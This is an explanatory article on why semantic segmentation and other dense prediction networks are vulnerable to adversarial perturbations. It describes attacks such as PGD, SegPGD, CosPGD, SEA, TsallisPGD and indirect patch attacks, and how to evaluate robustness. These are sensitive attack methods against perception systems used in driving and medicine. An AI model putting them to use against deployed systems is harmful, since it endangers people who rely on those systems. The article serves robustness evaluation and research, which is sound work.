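# Causes of adversarial vulnerability in semantic segmentation and other dense prediction networks

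## Dense prediction, adversarial perturbations and the proposed explanations

Dense prediction covers computer vision tasks in which a neural network gives an output for every pixel of an image. In semantic segmentation, the output is a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. In optical flow, it is a motion vector describing the pixel's movement between two video frames, and in depth estimation, it is a distance from the camera. Automated driving, robotics and medical image analysis use these outputs.

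Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input image can make these outputs wrong, sometimes at pixels far from the ones that changed. Researchers have known this since 2017 and have proposed several causes. They have studied the problem less than the same problem in image classification, where a network gives one label for the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still describes the robustness of segmentation as relatively underexplored.

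### How a network labels pixels

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents the fully convolutional network as the original deep-learning method for segmentation. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) built it from existing image classifiers in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. Classifiers of that period ended in fully connected layers, which combine features from all positions into one list of class scores. Long et al. replaced those layers with convolutions, small filters that apply the same weights at every position, so the network produced a coarse grid of class scores instead.

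Such a network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is the former classifier (its "backbone"), and it turns the image into a low-resolution map of what is in the image and roughly where. Its pooling layers shrink the map by summarising neighbouring values. This helps the network build up from edges to objects, but it loses detail, especially at object borders, as *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) points out. The decoder enlarges the map to the size of the input, and skip connections bring it finer features from earlier layers. Every pixel gets one score per class. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's label.

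Training compares these probabilities with a hand-labelled reference, one pixel at a time, and averages the result:

$$L(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_i(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $N$ the number of pixels, $y_i$ the correct class at pixel $i$ and $p_i(y_i\mid x)$ the probability the network gives that class. A pixel adds about 0.1 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Some papers use the sum without dividing by $N$, which doesn't affect the attacks below because they use only the sign of the gradient. Each pixel has its own term in the loss, but all the terms depend on the same image, so changing one input pixel can change many terms, and not always in the same direction.

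### Computing an adversarial perturbation

Training lowers $L$ by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises $L$ by adjusting the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down for classifiers as a constrained maximisation, and the same expression serves for segmentation once $L$ is the average over pixels:

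$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the adversarial perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change it makes to any single colour value. With the common budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can become any value from 112 to 128.

No formula gives the maximum directly, so attackers search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

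1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every colour value in the image.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the budget: clip any value that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and keep all values within the valid colour range.
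5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, and if time allows start again from other random points and keep the worst outcome.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older and weaker than PGD, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images from two small classification datasets and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The result does not apply unchanged to segmentation, because an attack's strength there also depends on how it weights the pixels.

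Even the plain version greatly reduces the accuracy of a network that was not trained to resist attacks. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran 300 iterations of it against PSPNet, a 2017 design that pools features over regions of several sizes, on the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 95.3% to 5.3% at a budget of 0.5/255. That is half of one step in an 8-bit colour value, so an ordinary image file could not store the perturbation. They also tested the newer ConvNeXt and vision-transformer backbones, but only in versions hardened by adversarial training, which uses perturbed images generated against the network as it learns.

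### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker wants

A threat model specifies which pixels an attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and what the attack is meant to achieve. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) defines the spatial part with two masks. The perturbation mask $M$ marks the pixels the attacker may change, and the fooling mask $F$ marks the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change.

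In a whole-image attack, $M$ covers every pixel and the budget keeps the change faint. A patch attack confines $M$ to a small region and usually drops the limit on visibility, since the patch represents a visible sticker or poster. In an indirect attack, $M$ and $F$ share no pixels, so the attacker alters the road or a building to change the labels of nearby cars. A patch attack is also indirect if it targets only pixels outside the patch. Nakka and Salzmann add a loss term to keep the labels outside $F$ unchanged, so that the rest of the scene still looks normal to anyone who inspects the output.

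An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct label (or for the network's original label) and succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack decreases the loss for wrong labels that the attacker chose in advance. A typical target relabels every pedestrian as the nearest background class.

PGD as described above is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights and gradients. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has white-box access, also knows what defence is in place, and designs the perturbation to get past it.

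### Measuring the damage

The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the reference assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones, unlike in pixel accuracy. In a toy dataset from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 86.6% of the pixels are background, 4.6% belong to circles and 8.8% to squares. A network that labels every pixel as background has a pixel accuracy of 86.6%, but its ratios are 0.866, 0 and 0, which give an mIoU of 28.9%. An attack that erases every pedestrian from the predicted segmentation of a street scene might likewise barely change the pixel accuracy.

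Attack success rate is the share of targeted pixels whose prediction changes as the attacker intended. In a targeted attack, these pixels take the attacker's chosen label; in an untargeted one, they lose their original label. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, notes that the fooling rate is well defined for classification but unclear for segmentation. Papers measure attacks on segmentation differently, so their numbers are seldom directly comparable. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, divide a network's score on attacked images by its score on clean ones. Nakka and Salzmann compare the prediction on the attacked image with the prediction on the clean image, not with the reference labels, and only inside the fooling mask.

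The receptive field of an output is the set of input pixels that can influence it. For one 3×3 convolution, the field is a square 3 pixels wide. A second such layer widens it to 5 pixels and a third to 7, so 49 input pixels can influence each output. Dilation spreads the nine weights of a filter apart. If neighbouring weights are spaced 1, 2 and 4 pixels apart in the three layers, the width grows from 3 to 7 to 15, and 225 input pixels can influence each output with no extra weights. Pooling over the whole image, or attention between all positions, extends the field to the entire image.

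A perturbation wholly outside an output's receptive field cannot change that output. Inside the field, the influence may be strong or close to zero, so some researchers use gradients to estimate an effective receptive field.

### The first demonstrations

Two groups published attacks on segmentation within weeks of each other in 2017. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced dense adversary generation, which assigns a wrong class to each pixel by randomly shuffling the class labels. Each iteration uses only the pixels that the network still labels correctly, and changes the image to raise the scores of their assigned wrong classes and lower those of the right ones. The attack stops when no such pixels remain, or after 200 iterations. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but the perturbations were small.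 For a fully convolutional network with the VGG backbone, the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 736 images from the Pascal VOC dataset, that network's mIoU fell from 65.49% to 4.09%.

As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which kept its values but destroyed its spatial arrangement, and the mIoU went back to 65.47%. The network's failure therefore depends on the spatial pattern of the perturbation, and the amount of noise hardly matters at this size. This result bears on every explanation that followed.

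Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, looked for one perturbation that works on any image. They averaged the gradient over the 2,975 Cityscapes training images to push the network's output towards a fixed target, the label map of an unrelated street. With a budget of 10/255, the network gave the target's label to 91.0% of the pixels in validation images not used to compute the perturbation. With a budget of 2/255, it did so for 60.9%. A second perturbation hid 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as pedestrians and preserved 86% of the background labels.

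Metzen and colleagues had not expected this to be possible. The receptive fields of neighbouring outputs overlap heavily, so an attacker cannot choose the perturbation separately for each output, and they presumed that this left fewer perturbations to choose from than in classification. When applied to PSPNet, the perturbation cut the network's score from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the new predictions overlapped with the intended target by only 9.5%.

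### Three explanations

The first explanation is dependence on context, meaning the image content outside a pixel's immediate neighbourhood. A grey patch is easier to recognise as road if there are cars on it, and segmentation networks became more accurate as their designers widened the area that each prediction draws on. Nakka and Salzmann argue that this widening also lets a perturbation affect distant pixels, whereas Metzen and colleagues saw the overlap between these areas as an obstacle to the attacker. If so, perturbations should do damage at a distance, and more of it in networks that use more context. In one of Nakka and Salzmann's tests, the attacker could alter only static scenery at least 100 pixels away from any vehicle or person. The targeted attack succeeded on 65% of the pixels in PSANet, which connects every position to every other, and on none in a plain fully convolutional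 network. Context is a weaker explanation for why plain networks, such as those Xie and colleagues tested, fail when the attacker can change the whole image.

A second account is based on spatial consistency, the agreement between predictions for the same pixels when they appear in different crops of an image. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) cut pairs of overlapping crops from an image, segmented each crop separately and compared the labels in the overlap. The labels mostly agreed in clean images. The account predicts that they will disagree in attacked images, because the perturbation was optimised for the full image and is less effective when the network receives only part of it. Xiao and colleagues observed this disagreement, but it is weaker evidence about causes than it seems,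 because the context account predicts much the same thing. If a pixel's wrong label depends on perturbed pixels far away, a crop that leaves those pixels out will also restore the right label. Several different causes may therefore produce the same inconsistency.

The third explanation is that segmentation networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help prediction on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Fine surface texture is a plausible example. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) recounts how Ilyas and colleagues used adversarially trained networks in 2019 to separate robust from non-robust features in classifiers. If segmentation networks rely on such features, changing the features they learn should change their robustness even when the architecture stays the same. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture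 Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports such a change in a convolutional network, which became much more robust to FGSM after training on images whose segments had been given new styles. FGSM is a weak attack, so the finding needs confirmation with stronger ones. The 2017 work by Metzen and colleagues also hints at this explanation. When they fed the network a universal perturbation without a photograph, it produced something close to the target label map, as if the perturbation were made of patterns that the network classifies as walls, roads and fences.

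These accounts are compatible. A fragile feature in one part of the image could cause errors elsewhere through context, and the predictions from different crops would then disagree. It is hard to determine how much each contributes.

### Comparing networks and altering one component

Much of the early evidence comes from attacking several published networks and ranking them. Arnab and colleagues did this with eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. The most robust was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at several scales. It did better under attack than PSPNet, which was more accurate on clean images. This comparison alone doesn't show that multiscale processing made the difference, because the two networks also differ in other layers and in training. The backbone matters too, since the ResNet version was more robust than the VGG version in both architectures that were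 tested with each. Size was a poor guide to robustness. E-Net, which has 1.5 megabytes of parameters, was about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net, which has 512.6. A network can also look robust merely because its gradients are uninformative and mislead the attack, a problem known as gradient masking.

Nakka and Salzmann removed one of these confounds. Four of their five networks, including the plain one, share a ResNet backbone, so the backbone cannot explain the gap between the plain network and PSANet. The layers on top of the backbone still differ in several respects.

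Dilated-Net allows a cleaner comparison because its front end works with or without the context module, a stack of dilated convolutions, so any difference in the result must come from that module. Arnab and colleagues found that adding the module made the network more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust at every perturbation budget they tried on Cityscapes, and at most budgets on Pascal VOC. This fits the context explanation, but the effect is small, and the module adds parameters as well as enlarging the receptive field.

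Matyasko and colleagues attacked a second PSPNet with the same backbone but adversarial training. Under the plain attack at 0.5/255, it still classified 42.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary version. The two networks have identical receptive fields, so receptive field size alone cannot determine how vulnerable a network is. The comparison does not show whether adversarial training changed the features the network relies on or the weight it gives to distant pixels.

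## Why many pixels make attack strength hard to measure

The 42.2% and 5.3% in that last comparison come from PGD with plain cross-entropy. With a different loss but the same budget and 300 iterations, Matyasko and colleagues brought the adversarially trained network down to 26.2% and the ordinary one to 0.2%. An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness, since a better search might find a worse perturbation. In segmentation, the attack borrowed from classification often gives a limit far above what a better search reaches, and the gap differs from network to network.

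### How pixels compete for the gradient

An attacker trying to fool a classifier has one label to change, and raising the loss moves the prediction closer to that change. In segmentation, the loss is averaged over 100,000 or more pixels, and it can rise without changing the predicted label of any more pixels.

The chain rule shows why. Let $u_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ at pixel $i$, which is the network's raw score before the softmax. The gradient that the attack follows is

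$$\nabla_x\sum_i L_i=\sum_i\sum_k\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\,\nabla_x u_{ik}$$

The factor $\partial L_i/\partial u_{ik}$ sets how much pixel $i$ counts in the sum. For cross-entropy, its size at the true class is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so a pixel counts more the more wrong it already is. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) showed in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the gradient over all $K$ logits of a pixel behaves the same way. Its squared length lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2$ and $(1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y)$, and both limits grow as $p_y$ falls.

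The loss gradient with respect to the true-class logit has size 0.1 for a pixel that is still correct with $p_y=0.9$, and 0.95 for one that is already wrong with $p_y=0.05$. If raising some colour value would lower the correct pixel's true-class logit and raise the wrong pixel's by the same amount, the wrong pixel outweighs the correct one by 9.5 to 1, so PGD lowers the colour value. This raises the loss and makes the wrong pixel more wrong, but it also makes the correct pixel harder to flip. Because PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, the correct pixel has no effect on that colour value.

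*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tracked correctly and wrongly classified pixels during an attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet, and found that the pixels already wrong supplied most of the loss. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) shows the effect in the output for one image, where 40 iterations of PGD made DeepLabV3, a 2017 network, assign one label to most of the scene. One region stayed correct because that was its true label.

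More iterations strengthen the attack because their small effects on correctly classified pixels accumulate. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet that had been adversarially trained with three-step PGD on Cityscapes, at a budget of 8/255. Its mIoU was 28.8% after 10 iterations of PGD, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. A test that stopped at 10 iterations, a reasonable number for a classifier, would have made the network look fairly robust.

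### Changing the weight of each pixel

The obvious remedy is to ignore pixels that are already wrong, as Xie and colleagues did in 2017. Gu and colleagues found that this works poorly over many iterations, because the ignored pixels can drift back to their correct labels. Their attack, SegPGD, splits the loss into the correct pixels $P^T$ and the wrong pixels $P^F$ and shifts the balance as the attack proceeds:

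$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{j\in P^T}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k\in P^F}L_k,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ is the total. The first iteration gives wrong pixels no weight, and the last weights both groups almost equally. The cross-entropy gradients are so unequal that this weighting stops offsetting the difference early in the attack. If the two pixels in the example kept their probabilities, the wrong one would outweigh the correct one again from iteration 21 of 100.

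CosPGD replaces the split with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the reference label, written as a vector $Y_i$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

$$L=\sum_i\cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(u_i),\,Y_i\big)\,L_i$$

CosPGD gives confidently correct pixels a weight near 1 and confidently wrong ones a weight near 0. Agnihotri and colleagues object to SegPGD's split between correct and wrong pixels because a pixel's weight jumps when its prediction switches between the two, which can make the attack oscillate. On DeepLabV3, they found that the gradient changed direction less often between iterations under CosPGD than under SegPGD or PGD.

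Because its weight is continuous, CosPGD also works on tasks where a pixel's prediction is not simply right or wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues tried to make RAFT, a 2020 optical flow network, predict no motion anywhere. On a driving scene, the predicted flow still showed much of a moving car's shape after five iterations of PGD, and a tree trunk was still visible after 40. After 40 iterations of CosPGD, the trunk was gone and the car had merged with its background. Uneven progress across the image is therefore a problem for attacks on dense prediction generally, although most of the measurements are from segmentation.

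Croce and colleagues proposed three other losses. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities $p$ and the reference $e_y$:

$$L_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This loss has an upper limit, and its gradient goes to zero as $p_y$ does. In classification, that would hinder an attacker trying to change a confidently wrong answer, but in segmentation the attack doesn't need to change pixels that are already confidently misclassified.

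The second loss is masked cross-entropy, which drops wrong pixels entirely:

$$L_{\mathrm{MCE}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{pixel still correct}]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

The third divides the masked loss by $N_y$, the number of pixels of class $y$ in the training images, to target mIoU. An attack on one image cannot optimise mIoU directly, because the score depends on all test images together. But the intersection over union of a class can never exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, so mIoU can never exceed the average of those shares across classes. Lowering that average lowers the upper bound on mIoU, and dividing by $N_y$ gives pixels of rare classes more weight.

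The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs all three losses for 300 iterations each and keeps the worst result. For pixel accuracy, it picks the most damaging perturbation for each image. For mIoU, which allows no such simple choice, it swaps perturbations one image at a time until the score stops falling. SEA uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Croce and colleagues had noticed that the search sometimes got stuck at the allowed budget whatever the loss, so SEA starts with a larger one. It runs 90 iterations at twice the allowed budget, 90 at one and a half times, and 120 at the allowed budget, projecting the perturbation to the smaller budget at each reduction. This schedule beat both a single run of 300 iterations and three restarts of 100 iterations in almost every case.

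TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in 2026, makes the weighting adjustable. It uses the Tsallis cross-entropy,

$$L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

whose gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. At $q=1$ this factor is 1 and the attack is plain PGD. As $q$ falls, the attack concentrates on pixels the network still labels correctly with high confidence. Matyasko and colleagues derived a lower bound on the gradient's size that peaks at $p_y=(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.75 for $q=-2$ and 0.5 for $q=0$. The attack moves $q$ from −2 to 1 in a straight line, so it starts with the most secure pixels and ends with all of them.

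For the two pixels in the example, the formulas give the following true-logit gradients. Only the ratio within each row matters.

| Loss | Correct pixel ($p_y=0.9$) | Wrong pixel ($p_y=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| SegPGD, first iteration | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| CosPGD (two classes, weight held fixed during the step) | 0.099 | 0.050 |
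| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| TsallisPGD, $q=-2$ | 0.073 | 0.0001 |
| TsallisPGD, $q=0$ | 0.090 | 0.048 |

The Jensen-Shannon loss has a weaker effect than its description suggests. It reduces the imbalance from 9.5 to about 2, and the wrong pixel drops below the correct one only when the wrong pixel's $p_y$ is less than about 0.017.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

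All the attacks above fix the budget and look for the most damage. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Their attack, ALMAProx, solves

$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to at least 99\% of pixels being wrong}$$

The 99% is the usual setting. The problem is hard because it has roughly one constraint per pixel. ALMAProx turns the constraints into penalties added to the objective (an augmented Lagrangian), rescales the penalties during the attack, and masks some of the constraints. It handles the $\ell_\infty$ norm in a separate step because only the colour value with the largest change affects the norm, so the norm has no useful gradient in most directions.

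The result is a distance for each image, so there is no need to choose a budget. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) report that ALMAProx made an ordinary PSPNet misclassify 99.18% of the pixels in a randomly selected Cityscapes image. It changed no colour value by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.28/255. Rony and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks overestimated the perturbation needed to fool segmentation networks.

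Researchers disagree about how strong ALMAProx is against hardened networks. Croce and colleagues adapted their own losses to the same task and report that these beat ALMAProx by a large margin, especially on adversarially trained networks. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks against each network, including ALMAProx and the attacks from SEA, and found that none dominated the rest. However, they had to shrink any ALMAProx perturbation that exceeded 8/255, which may disadvantage an attack designed without a budget. They also used the ten attacks to re-evaluate published adversarially trained models and found most of them far less robust than reported. The safest course for an evaluator is to run several attacks of different kinds.

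### What the comparisons between attacks measured

Each new attack came with evidence that it beat the previous ones. Gu and colleagues found that SegPGD lowered mIoU more than PGD did in the same number of iterations. They tested PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each trained with and without adversarial examples, on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Agnihotri and colleagues then compared PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on Pascal VOC, using versions of the same two networks trained without adversarial examples. After 100 iterations at about the same perturbation limit, DeepLabV3's mIoU was 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD.

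Croce and colleagues tested newer networks, including UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone and Segmenter with a vision transformer, at budgets from 0.25/255 to 12/255. SEA lowered pixel accuracy more than SegPGD and CosPGD in every test, by up to 17.2 and 28.5 percentage points respectively. The gaps depended heavily on the budget. On an adversarially trained UPerNet, all the attacks left between 88% and 91% of pixels correct at 4/255, and their results differed clearly only at 8/255 and above. SegPGD was stronger than CosPGD in these tests, the opposite of what Agnihotri and colleagues had found.

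The optimiser is part of the explanation. Croce and colleagues reimplemented SegPGD and CosPGD using ordinary PGD with a fixed step size, which they tuned at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other budgets, but they ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. Matyasko and colleagues later ran every loss with the same optimiser, including the shrinking budget, against the same adversarially trained UPerNet. The table gives the percentage of pixels still classified correctly on Pascal VOC at 12/255, after 300 iterations per loss.

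| Attack | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | – | 53.1 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7 |
| SEA (three losses) | 28.1 | – |

Results for the two losses that already had the better optimiser hardly changed, while CosPGD improved by 22 points and overtook SegPGD. Much of CosPGD's apparent weakness in the earlier test therefore came from the optimiser. The two tests can't separate the effect of the adaptive step size from that of the shrinking budget, because both changed at once. The loss still matters, because plain cross-entropy leaves 53.1% of pixels correct even with the better optimiser.

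Across 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank among the six single-loss attacks. For pixel accuracy, its average rank was 1.38, compared with 2.43 for masked cross-entropy and 5.95 for plain cross-entropy. Its lead over the runner-up is often less than one percentage point, and SEA's three runs together did better on the network in the table, using three times as much computation.

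The best weighting depends on the perturbation budget. When Matyasko and colleagues held $q$ fixed on the same UPerNet, the best value for pixel accuracy was 0.5 at 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255, so a stronger focus on the secure pixels worked better at larger budgets. The order was the same for Segmenter on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. Croce and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with masked cross-entropy strongest at large budgets and the Jensen-Shannon loss often better at small ones. They conjecture that a small perturbation leaves many wrong pixels close to flipping back, so the attack must still account for them, while a large perturbation moves them far enough from the boundary that the attack can ignore them.

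### Clean accuracy and architecture as predictors

A survey of many networks might reveal whether context or some other design choice makes them vulnerable. The largest so far is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 trained segmentation networks on four datasets and 61 object detectors on two. For segmentation, it runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 iterations each and records the lowest mIoU that any of the three attacks reached.

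Almost every segmentation network failed completely at the common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. This shows that ordinary training doesn't give robustness at that budget, but it leaves no differences between networks to explain. A smaller budget might have left some. Under SEA, an ordinary UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone kept 70.0% of its pixels correct at 0.25/255, 31.1% at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255, so 8/255 is far above the range in which such networks could differ.

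The benchmark also includes attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the largest single change. Under these attacks, mIoU correlated strongly and positively with accuracy on clean images. Two recent designs, SegFormer and InternImage, kept some accuracy with large backbones. Some of the correlation may arise because the benchmark scores the mIoU that remains after an attack, so a network that starts higher can lose the same share as another and still finish higher. Dividing the mIoU under attack by the clean mIoU, as Arnab and colleagues did, would remove that effect.

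Architecture type is a limited predictor of robustness to attack. Networks with transformer backbones were much more robust than convolutional ones to blur, noise, bad weather and other ordinary corruptions, but the benchmark reports no comparable advantage under attack. Robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks. Among object detectors tested with PGD and a close variant, clean accuracy correlated weakly and positively with robustness, and the few detectors that stood out had large backbones.

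The benchmark uses 20 iterations on the grounds that this is enough to rank networks, even if more would lower every score. Results from Gu and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They used plain PGD to attack two adversarially trained PSPNets on Pascal VOC, one trained with three-step PGD and the other with a 2021 method called DDC-AT. The DDC-AT network had the higher mIoU after 20 iterations, 19.0% against 17.3%, but the lower after 40, 14.3% against 15.8%. The benchmark uses three attacks, which makes such a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

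### Comparing networks under a weak attack

To identify causes, researchers usually attack two networks that differ in some component and attribute the difference in damage to that component. This assumes the attack comes equally close to the worst perturbation on both networks. If it doesn't, the component may only have made the network harder to optimise against.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations of SegPGD, but less robust from five iterations on. The choice of iteration count could therefore have determined whether a researcher concluded that PSPNet's pooling over several region sizes was protective or harmful. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 looked more robust from the start. But even that ranking compares two networks with mIoU close to zero, so it would be weak evidence about pooling.

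The problem may be worse for context than for other components. In a network with wide context, each colour value influences more output pixels, so the losses at more pixels push it in conflicting directions. Plain cross-entropy attacks could then lose more of their strength on the networks that should be fragile if the context explanation is right, making those networks look more robust than they are. This is a conjecture, since the comparisons above did not vary context while holding the rest of the network fixed. Even so, the 2018 rankings, which rest on FGSM and PGD with plain cross-entropy, need repeating with stronger attacks before they can serve as evidence for or against the context explanation.

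Some checks on attack strength are easy to run. Croce and colleagues raised the budget until accuracy fell to zero, which showed that the gradients still carried usable information and that the search had got stuck. They also found that increasing the iterations from 50 to 300 made SEA much stronger, while increasing them to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points more. Neither check replaces an attack that works without gradients, and SEA doesn't include one. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA can therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on gradient masking. The same concern applies to networks with a structured inference step after the last layer.

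The adversarially trained Cityscapes PSPNet still outperforms the ordinary one under the stronger attacks, but the gap is large only at small budgets. At 0.25/255, the lowest pixel accuracy under any of the six losses was 6.5% for the ordinary network and 62.9% for the adversarially trained one. At 1/255 the gap had almost closed, with accuracies of 0.0% and 2.7%, so the evidence that receptive field size is not the sole cause comes from the smaller budgets. Plain cross-entropy alone would have given the adversarially trained network an accuracy of 16.2% at 1/255, but most of that apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the attack.

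## How context lets distant pixels change a prediction

The size of a network's receptive field doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable the network is, but it may determine which pixels an attacker can use. The clearest evidence comes from indirect attacks, which change the prediction in one part of an image by perturbing pixels in another. When such an attack works, the network has spread the perturbation's effect across the image, most likely through the layers that gather context.

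### Routes across the image

The encoder produces a feature vector $h_i$ at each position $i$ of its low-resolution map. A plain fully convolutional network (FCN) predicts the class at $i$ from $h_i$. A network with a context module also computes a vector $c_i$ from the features at other positions, and its class scores $u_i$ depend on both:

$$u_i=g(h_i,\,c_i)$$

A perturbation too far away to affect $h_i$ can change the prediction only through $c_i$.

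Dilated convolutions widen the area that $h_i$ itself covers. They can form a separate module, as in Dilated-Net, or be part of the backbone, as in the dilated residual network (DRN). Each layer extends this area by a fixed distance, so a perturbation spreads outwards in steps and may weaken at each one.

Pyramid pooling, the method in PSPNet, divides the map into regions and gives every position the average of the features in its region. PSPNet does this at four scales, the coarsest of which is the whole image. For a region $R$ the average is

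$$c_R=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}h_j$$

If a perturbation shifts the features by $\Delta$ at a fraction $\rho$ of the positions in a region, the average over the region shifts by $\rho\Delta$. Every position in the region receives this same shift, however far it is from the perturbation. The shift is smaller when fewer positions change. If 2.3% of positions change, each must change by about 43 times the desired shift in the average. At 9%, the factor is about 11.

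PSANet and DANet use learned long-range links, which replace the plain average with a weighted sum:

$$c_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j$$

The network computes the weights $a_{ij}$ from the image. PSANet computes them in two branches, one that collects information for each position from all the others and one that distributes each position's information to all the others. A distant position can have a large weight, so perturbing even a small area there may strongly affect the prediction.

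### Attacking one region through another

Nakka and Salzmann designed their attack to test these routes. Their perturbation mask $M$ and fooling mask $F$ contain a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The targeted version solves

$$\min_\delta\sum_{j:\,F_j=1}J\big(y^t_j,\,f(x+M\odot\delta)_j\big)+\sum_{j:\,F_j=0}J\big(\hat y_j,\,f(x+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

with a limit on the size of $M\odot\delta$. $J$ is the cross-entropy at one pixel, $f(\cdot)_j$ is the network's output there, $\hat y_j$ is the label it gave on the clean image and $y^t_j$ is the label the attacker wants. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies element by element, so the perturbation is zero wherever $M$ is zero. The attack is indirect when $M\odot F=0$.

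The first sum pushes the targeted pixels towards their new labels, and the second preserves the rest of the scene. An untargeted attack replaces the first term with $-J(\hat y_j,\cdot)$. Neither attack needs reference labels, because $\hat y_j$ comes from the network.

Since most of the image lies outside $F$, the second sum can outweigh the first. To prevent this, Nakka and Salzmann in the preprint ignore any pixel that already has its desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3. Later attacks adopted similar masked losses. Pixels outside $F$ kept their labels more than 98% of the time.

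### The distance test

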